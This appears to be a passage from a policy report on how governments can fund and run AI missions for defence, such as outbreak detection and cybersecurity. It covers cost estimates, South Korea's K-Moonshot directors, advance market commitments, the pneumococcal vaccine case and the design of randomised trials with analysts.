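Money for defence usually has to come from something else, and growth missions can be very valuable. Clancy estimates that an average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as giving a dollar to someone earning $50,000 a year. He also finds that the benefits of faster science outweigh the likely harm from engineered pandemics, unless one gives substantial weight to the end of civilisation.

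Wealth also protects people. Fan and colleagues estimate that the risk of an influenza pandemic costs high-income countries about 0.3% of national income a year, compared with 1.6% in lower-middle-income countries. High-income countries would suffer only 28,000 of the 720,000 expected deaths a year. Income helps pay for hospitals, vaccines and sick leave, though these countries differ in other ways too.

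Clancy summarises economic models by Charles Jones and Leopold Aschenbrenner in which people care more about survival as they get richer, and so devote more of their research to safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, faster growth can reduce the total risk, because society sooner becomes rich enough to prioritise safety. The rising share of research spending that goes to health is consistent with the theory.

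These arguments support growth in general, but they give little reason to count any one mission as protection. Suppose a £100m robotics mission adds £300m to national income. If the government collects 40% of this in tax and spends 1% of the revenue on protection, the mission pays for £1.2m of extra safety. In these models, society also becomes safer only because somebody funds safety research, and a defensive mission is one way to do that.

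The robotics mission might still be the better investment. In the invented example, it returns £200m after its cost, more than three times as much as flood forecasting. But officials should subtract from both missions the benefits that would have happened anyway. If companies would have produced 70% of the robotics mission's £300m in benefits without public money, the mission added only £90m, less than its £100m cost.

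Domestic industry can contribute to resilience more directly. A country with its own vaccine factory does not have to wait for foreign governments to serve their own citizens first, and one with its own computers can keep running important models if a supplier cuts it off. This argument is convincing when officials can name the emergency, the product it would require and the reason foreign suppliers might withhold that product. Vaccines, grid transformers and computing power for hospitals probably qualify, while humanoid robots and cheaper advertising software do not.

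### Adding a defensive requirement

A government can often pursue both growth and defence by writing a defensive requirement into a growth mission. Under the UK government's guidance, officials can already make security an objective or a condition that every option must meet, just as a building project might have to cut emissions by 25%. The table shows how this could work for four of South Korea's K-Moonshot missions.

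| Growth mission | Possible requirement | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| New drugs | Develop antivirals against one family of viruses, and restrict access to the design models | A candidate drug is ready for trials within five years |
| Solar cells | Design a system that can power a clinic when the grid fails | A test clinic runs for three days off the grid |
| Humanoid robots | Let owners replace the cryptography that protects software updates | Outside testers fail to install a forged update |
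| Semiconductors | Reserve some capacity for medical and grid equipment | The factory delivers a test order within six months |

Requirements can be good value because they avoid much of the problem of uptake. If every new robot has replaceable cryptography, buyers do not have to install anything. Suppose a requirement costs £5m, has a 90% chance of working and brings the change forward by three years, with full uptake and £10m of losses averted each year. It would avoid £27m of harm, or £5.40 for every pound spent, compared with £1.62 for flood forecasting. These numbers are also invented, but small changes to products that people already want to buy could plausibly avoid more harm per pound than many separate missions.

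If every department adds its own requirement, the mission may end up with no clear goal. One defensive requirement per mission is probably enough, with its own budget and a test that the mission must pass before its next payment. A requirement without a budget will be the first thing a director drops when the project runs late.

If a mission's main product is a general protein-design model that anyone can download, the government would have to restrict the model's release or stop funding it, because an extra requirement would not be enough.

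A country with £1bn for AI might put £100m into flood forecasting, £100m into pathogen detection and up to £100m into finding and repairing flaws. It could fund the flaw mission in stages and stop if uptake looked unlikely to reach the 37.5% needed to cover the mission's cost. A long pilot would be a mistake, because the mission gains only six months and a pilot of that length could use up all of them. The other £700m could go to growth and science, with perhaps £20m set aside for defensive requirements. No formula produces this split, and a country that already has good flood warnings should spend less on them.

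## Running a mission so that defenders use the result

In the invented scoring example, the flaw-finding mission covers its cost only if at least 37.5% of the intended defenders use the tool. Whether that many do depends largely on how officials run the mission, including who tries the early versions and what the government pays for.

"The tool isn't the defence," Moulange writes. He has in mind the many papers that announce an AI tool for biology and promise that it will speed up vaccine development. Often nobody has checked whether vaccine developers need the tool, whether it improves on what they already use, or whether they know it exists. Those who do find it may spend a month getting it to work because the instructions are poor. A company that made these mistakes would soon run out of customers, but a research funder may never notice. Moulange asks funders to do three things:

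1. Confirm that the intended users want the tool.
2. Give them prototypes early.
3. Measure how much better they do their work with it.

A survey is weak evidence of demand, because few hospitals will say no to a free tool. A small commitment, such as two days a month of a named analyst's time, is better evidence. If a mission meant for 200 hospitals cannot find ten that will agree to this, its managers should rethink the tool before building it.

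Early prototypes let builders correct mistakes while they are still easy to fix, and give defenders time to learn to use the tool well. Moulange also points out that government scientists working on defence may have some of the worst access to AI, partly because official computer systems change so slowly. A mission may therefore have to pay for new computers and security approvals before these scientists can try a prototype.

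Watching people work can also change what a mission builds. CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study* (2025) followed 45 analysts at the security company eSentire, who asked GPT-4 just over 3,000 questions in ten months, or about seven each per month. Only 4% of the requests were for a direct answer, such as whether a file was malicious. The analysts mostly wanted evidence to help them decide, so a tool that only gave verdicts would have suited them badly.

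### Choosing how to pay

| Instrument | What the government pays for | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Research effort | Nobody knows yet what will work | A team can finish its project without finding a user |
| Prize | A result that passes a test | Officials can define success but not the best method | Teams need other money until they win |
| Programme director | A group of projects that one person can change | Several teams' work has to fit together | A director without real powers can only advise |
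| Government purchase | A product that already exists | Public bodies are the main users | Equipment can stay in its box |
| Advance market commitment | A future product, once people buy it | Companies could make it but doubt that it will sell | Officials must set the price and requirements early |

Grants are the usual choice for early research, but the funder has to pick projects while knowing less about their chances than the researchers do. A prize avoids this problem if officials can test the result. In its AI Cyber Challenge, DARPA planted flaws in software and could count how many each system repaired. Officials would have no such test for "better pandemic preparedness". Even a good prize rewards a demonstration, which doesn't ensure that defenders will use the tool, so the government could hold back some of the money until they do. For example, it could withhold a third until ten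 hospitals have used the winning tool for six months.

Programme directors suit missions whose plans will have to change. DARPA hires its programme managers for a few years at a time, gives each a budget, and lets them drop a failing team and move the money to another. South Korea's science ministry promised something similar in February 2026, when it said K-Moonshot's 12 directors would have "strong authority", The Asia Business Daily reported.

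The directors' powers are less clear. Directors can plan and coordinate projects, but critics told Digital Today, a Korean technology news site, that they cannot approve anything. *Budget Authority for Program Directors Crucial for 'K-Moonshot' Success* (Park, 2026) describes a brief in which South Korea's Science and Technology Policy Institute reports that directors can only advise on budgets outside the main projects. The institute wants each director to control a budget for the whole mission and to be able to suspend, merge or expand projects. A defensive mission especially needs these powers, because its director may have to move money from building a tool to installing it.

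Finding directors is also hard. The director of the AI scientists mission offered to resign in June, citing personal reasons. The ministry first planned to manage without a new recruit, but advertised the post in August. According to The Asia Business Daily's *K-Moonshot Faces First Major Test*, company founders may have conflicts of interest, while professors often lack experience of bringing products to market. The new director's term ends in July 2029, according to the same newspaper's *Science Ministry Invites Applications for K-Moonshot AI Scientist Mission PD*. The mission's deadline is six years later, so at least one handover is likely, and the mission needs written goals that a successor can take over.

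### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

An advance market commitment is a promise to help pay for a product that does not yet exist, provided companies make it and somebody wants it. In *Advance Market Commitments*, Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) review the best-known example, which they helped to design. In 2007 Canada, Italy, Norway, Russia, Britain and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5bn for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was then killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries.

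Gavi, an alliance that helps poorer countries buy vaccines, launched the scheme in 2009. It offered companies ten-year contracts at no more than $3.50 a dose, with a subsidy on top for the early doses. A company's share of the subsidy depended on how much it promised to produce. One that committed to 30 million of the 200 million doses needed each year would earn 15% of the subsidy, or $225m. With a simple payment per dose, a single supplier could have built a small factory and slowly collected all the money.

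By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were using the vaccine, and supply was enough for more than 50 million children a year. Kremer and colleagues estimate that the vaccine saved 700,000 lives. If none of those children would have been vaccinated in time without the commitment, the $1.5bn subsidy cost about $2,100 per life saved. If nine tenths of them would have been, it cost about $21,000, which is still good value.

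The main dispute is over how much credit the commitment deserves. Kremer and colleagues accept that nobody knows what would have happened without it, but they compare the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi supported over a similar period without such a commitment. Coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine. Had it caught up only as fast as for rotavirus, 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine. The comparison relies heavily on one other vaccine, and reviewers in *Unjournal Evals* suggested further checks on the estimates.

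*Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020), by the medical charity MSF (Doctors Without Borders), is much more critical. It points out that a pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000 and that others were already in development. Poor countries lacked the vaccine because of its price. Pfizer and GSK received 82% of the fund, and relying on two suppliers led to shortages of up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014. MSF reports that the shortages delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries and that an estimated 26 million children were born without access to it.

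MSF also thinks $3.50 was too much. The Serum Institute of India now sells a version for $1.55, according to Secure PCV Collaborators' *Historic Milestone*. Kremer and colleagues concede that at least one of the companies would probably have accepted less. But they calculate that offering $3.50 was still better than offering $2 if there was even a 4% risk that the companies would refuse the lower price, because a refusal would have led to so many deaths.

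A final evaluation for Gavi supports part of each side's case. It found no evidence that the commitment sped up research on the vaccines in development, and it judged price competition weak. It also found that the commitment increased supply and probably raised coverage, though demand might have been high without it. The pneumococcal case is therefore reasonable evidence that a commitment can get a nearly finished product made and used, but it gives little reason to expect one to lead companies to invent an AI defence.

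For a product still far off, a government should fund the research with grants and also commit to rewarding the product's use. It could promise £20,000 to each of the first 1,000 hospitals and water companies that run an approved security tool for a year. That would cost at most £20m, and nothing if no tool qualified. Each organisation could contribute £1,000 itself. Kremer and colleagues recommend such a contribution for distant products because it stops public money going to a product that meets the specification but nobody wants. They also warn against setting it too high, since that can keep out the people the scheme is meant to help.

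### Trials with defenders so far

Moulange wants randomised trials that test whether AI helps expert defenders, like those that already test whether it helps novices with laboratory work. Researchers have run several trials with defenders since 2025, but the good evidence is mostly about network security. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) randomly assigned 167 professional analysts to sort suspicious emails with or without help from a Microsoft AI agent. Those who saw the agent's verdicts found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. Most of the gain came from analysts not having to read emails the agent had classified as harmless.

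Bono also planted mistakes. When the agent had wrongly cleared a malicious email, analysts who saw its verdict missed the threat 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts without AI. He concludes that people may as well skip the emails the agent clears, because they will usually agree with it. Skipping cleared cases may be acceptable for email, where an organisation has other protections, but it would be dangerous for detecting outbreaks, because AI agents in the surveillance test by Bhasin and colleagues often dismissed rare but dangerous organisms as background.

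Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent. IT Brief New Zealand describes a trial with 148 security analysts that also found that AI improved speed and accuracy, but a company that sells such a tool supported that trial too. A government should have an independent group repeat these trials before it buys a tool based on their results.

*Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews* (Ishikane, Kataoka and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial closest to outbreak work. Five reviewers at Japan's national centre for emerging infectious diseases summarised and assessed papers on mpox, completing 20 tasks, nine of them with AI summaries. The summaries saved 7.9 minutes per paper on average, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 minutes lost to 17.3 minutes saved. All the extracted information was correct with and without AI. The trial was too small to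 show whether the tool saves time, and it did not test whether analysts would detect an outbreak sooner.

Speed can also hide errors. Dhokotera, Joubert and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Data Analysis*, tested staff and students at a Swiss public health institute. People who did a whole analysis inside ChatGPT took 38 minutes on average, against 45 for those who used ordinary statistical software with ChatGPT's help. The two groups had similar scores, but only one of the 15 people in the faster group avoided serious mistakes, compared with about four of 15 in the other. The researchers had to drop a group that would have worked without AI because only 31 of the 338 people invited took part.

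Trials of how much AI helps potential attackers have been much larger than the Japanese trial. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes one with 157 participants, commissioned by Britain's AI Security Institute. METR, which evaluates AI models, published lessons from another in which 153 novices were given basic laboratory tasks (METR, 2026). Governments need to know how much a model helps defenders as well as attackers, because one that helps attackers a little may help defenders a lot, or not at all.

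### A trial for outbreak analysts

A mission building an AI tool for disease surveillance could recruit 40 analysts from public-health agencies and give each 14 simulated cases. In each case, the analyst would receive a month of wastewater readings, laboratory reports and hospital admissions, one simulated day at a time, and could raise an alarm on any day.

| Cases per analyst | What happens | What the trial measures |
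|---|---|---|
| 8 | An outbreak begins on a hidden day | Days until a correct alarm |
| 4 | There is no outbreak | False alarms |
| 2 | An outbreak begins, but the AI tool wrongly dismisses it | Whether the analyst still detects it |

Each analyst works on half the cases of each kind with the AI tool and the other half with the agency's usual software. A computer randomly chooses which cases each analyst does with AI and the order in which cases appear. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) used a similar design with 101 doctors. Comparing each analyst's work with and without AI prevents differences in skill between analysts from distorting the result, which matters when a country has few experts to recruit.

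*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) identifies several ways a randomized trial of an AI tool can go wrong. The developer may update the model during the trial, so the organisers should fix one version. Analysts may use another AI model on cases they are meant to complete without AI, so they should work on computers that block other models. The organisers should publish the outcome measures and the planned analysis before the trial begins. Every analyst needs a day of practice with the tool, because in the trial METR describes, 40% of participants never uploaded an image for the AI to examine.

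The organisers should also run the AI surveillance tool on the same cases without an analyst. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reports that AI agents working alone beat most human teams in a live hacking contest and came second overall. If the surveillance tool does better alone than with an analyst, the organisers should change how analysts work with it before buying more licences.

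The main result is how many days earlier analysts raise the alarm with AI. If nobody raises it, the case counts as detected on the last day. Assume that one analyst's detection time varies from case to case with a standard deviation of five days. Each analyst has four ordinary outbreaks with AI and four without, so the standard error of the average gain is:

5 × √(1/4 + 1/4) ÷ √40 ≈ 0.56 days

The 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus about 1.1 days. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger if the tool helps some analysts much more than others.

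Before the trial, officials have to decide what gain would justify the cost. If infections double every three days, an alarm two days earlier means 37% fewer people infected when the response begins. With two days as the minimum worthwhile gain, they could commit to this rule:

| Estimated gain | Decision |
|---|---|
| Less than 0.9 days | End funding for the tool, because a two-day gain is very unlikely |
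| 0.9 to 2 days | Redesign the tool once and repeat the trial |
| 2 days or more | Expand its use, if the other measures are acceptable |

This rule would end funding for a useless tool about 95% of the time, and for a tool with a true two-day gain only about one time in 40. Officials should also halt the expansion if analysts with AI miss clearly more of the outbreaks that the tool dismisses than analysts without AI do, or if false alarms rise beyond what laboratories could check. Forty attempts in each condition would probably reveal a gap in missed outbreaks as large as the one Bono found.

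At 90 minutes a case, the trial would take each analyst about three working days. At the Swiss response rate, the organisers would have to invite more than 430 people to get 40, so agencies should make taking part a paid duty. The trial METR describes cost $1.9m and occupied four people for over a year, including preparation. Developers released four new frontier models while the trial itself was running. A desk exercise should be cheaper, but its results could become outdated just as fast. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 people who run such trials, lists standard task libraries among the emerging solutions. A mission that kept its 14 cases secret could test a new model on them with fresh analysts within weeks.

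Simulated cases cannot show whether analysts will open the tool on a quiet working day. If the tool passes, the government could introduce it region by region in random order and record how often they use it. The regions still waiting would serve as the comparison.

### How missions go wrong

| What goes wrong | Early sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Officials relabel existing projects as defensive | Most projects began before the mission, with the same staff and milestones | Independent reviewers check a sample and remove old work from the total |
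| The work drifts toward military or commercial customers | The intended user named in project plans changes | The minister must approve any change of user in public |
| Nobody installs the tool | Organisations sign up, but few people use it each week | Pay suppliers for use, and stop development if use stays below a set level |
| The mission depends on one foreign supplier | Main tasks fail when staff try another company's model | Fund a second supplier and practise switching |
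| The results help attackers | Outside testers can use a prototype to do harm | Reviewers from outside the mission can delay or block a release |

Relabelling existing work is easy to miss because it makes a mission look active from the first day. South Korea's expected spending on K-Moonshot in 2027 included projects already in preparation. Including them is fine if they serve the mission, but they show little about what the mission has added. To check for relabelling, reviewers can compare a team's papers from before and after the grant.

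A mission often starts to drift from its defensive purpose through a sensible decision. A company that has built an outbreak detector may find that an army or a drug maker will pay more for it than a health agency, and the income could keep the product available. This is a problem for the mission only if work for the new customer displaces work for the health agency. Directors can also have conflicts of interest. South Korea's ministry planned rules to keep directors from reviewing projects in which they have a stake, and a defensive mission should have the same rules from the start.

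Even a small tool can make its users dependent on a supplier. The Japanese centre used OpenAI's o3 to produce its summaries, so if it had lost access to that model, it would have had to adapt and test the system again. Trying a second model once a quarter would show how long a switch would take.

A stopping rule works best when the government releases money in stages, as the Korean institute recommends. For a £100m mission with a 40% chance of failure, expected spending falls to £64m if officials can recognise failure and stop after spending £10m. They can then spend the money saved on another defensive mission. Some work, such as vaccine development, takes too long for officials to judge the final product early, so the first stages need their own tests, such as whether a candidate is ready for trials.

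Mission directors will usually want one more year, and ministers may not want to admit a failure before an election. The rule for ending a mission should therefore be public from the start, and the people who apply it should not depend on the mission for their income.

### What to check in the first, third and fifth years

These indicators are for the outbreak-analysis mission. The numbers are only examples, and officials should set their own before the first payment.

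| | First year | Third year | Fifth year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Ten agencies have tried a prototype | 30% of intended analysts use the tool every week | 60% use it every week, and agencies pay part of the cost |
| Benefit | Officials have measured how fast analysts work without the tool | The trial finds a gain of at least two days | Unannounced exercises show the same gain |
| New work | At least half of the projects are new | Teams' papers have moved toward the mission's goal | Agencies have permanent posts for the work |
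| Suppliers | A second model can do the main tasks | The service has run on it for a week | Staff can switch within a day |
| Help to attackers | Outside reviewers have examined the planned results | Testers using current models find no serious misuse | The same is true of everything the mission has released |
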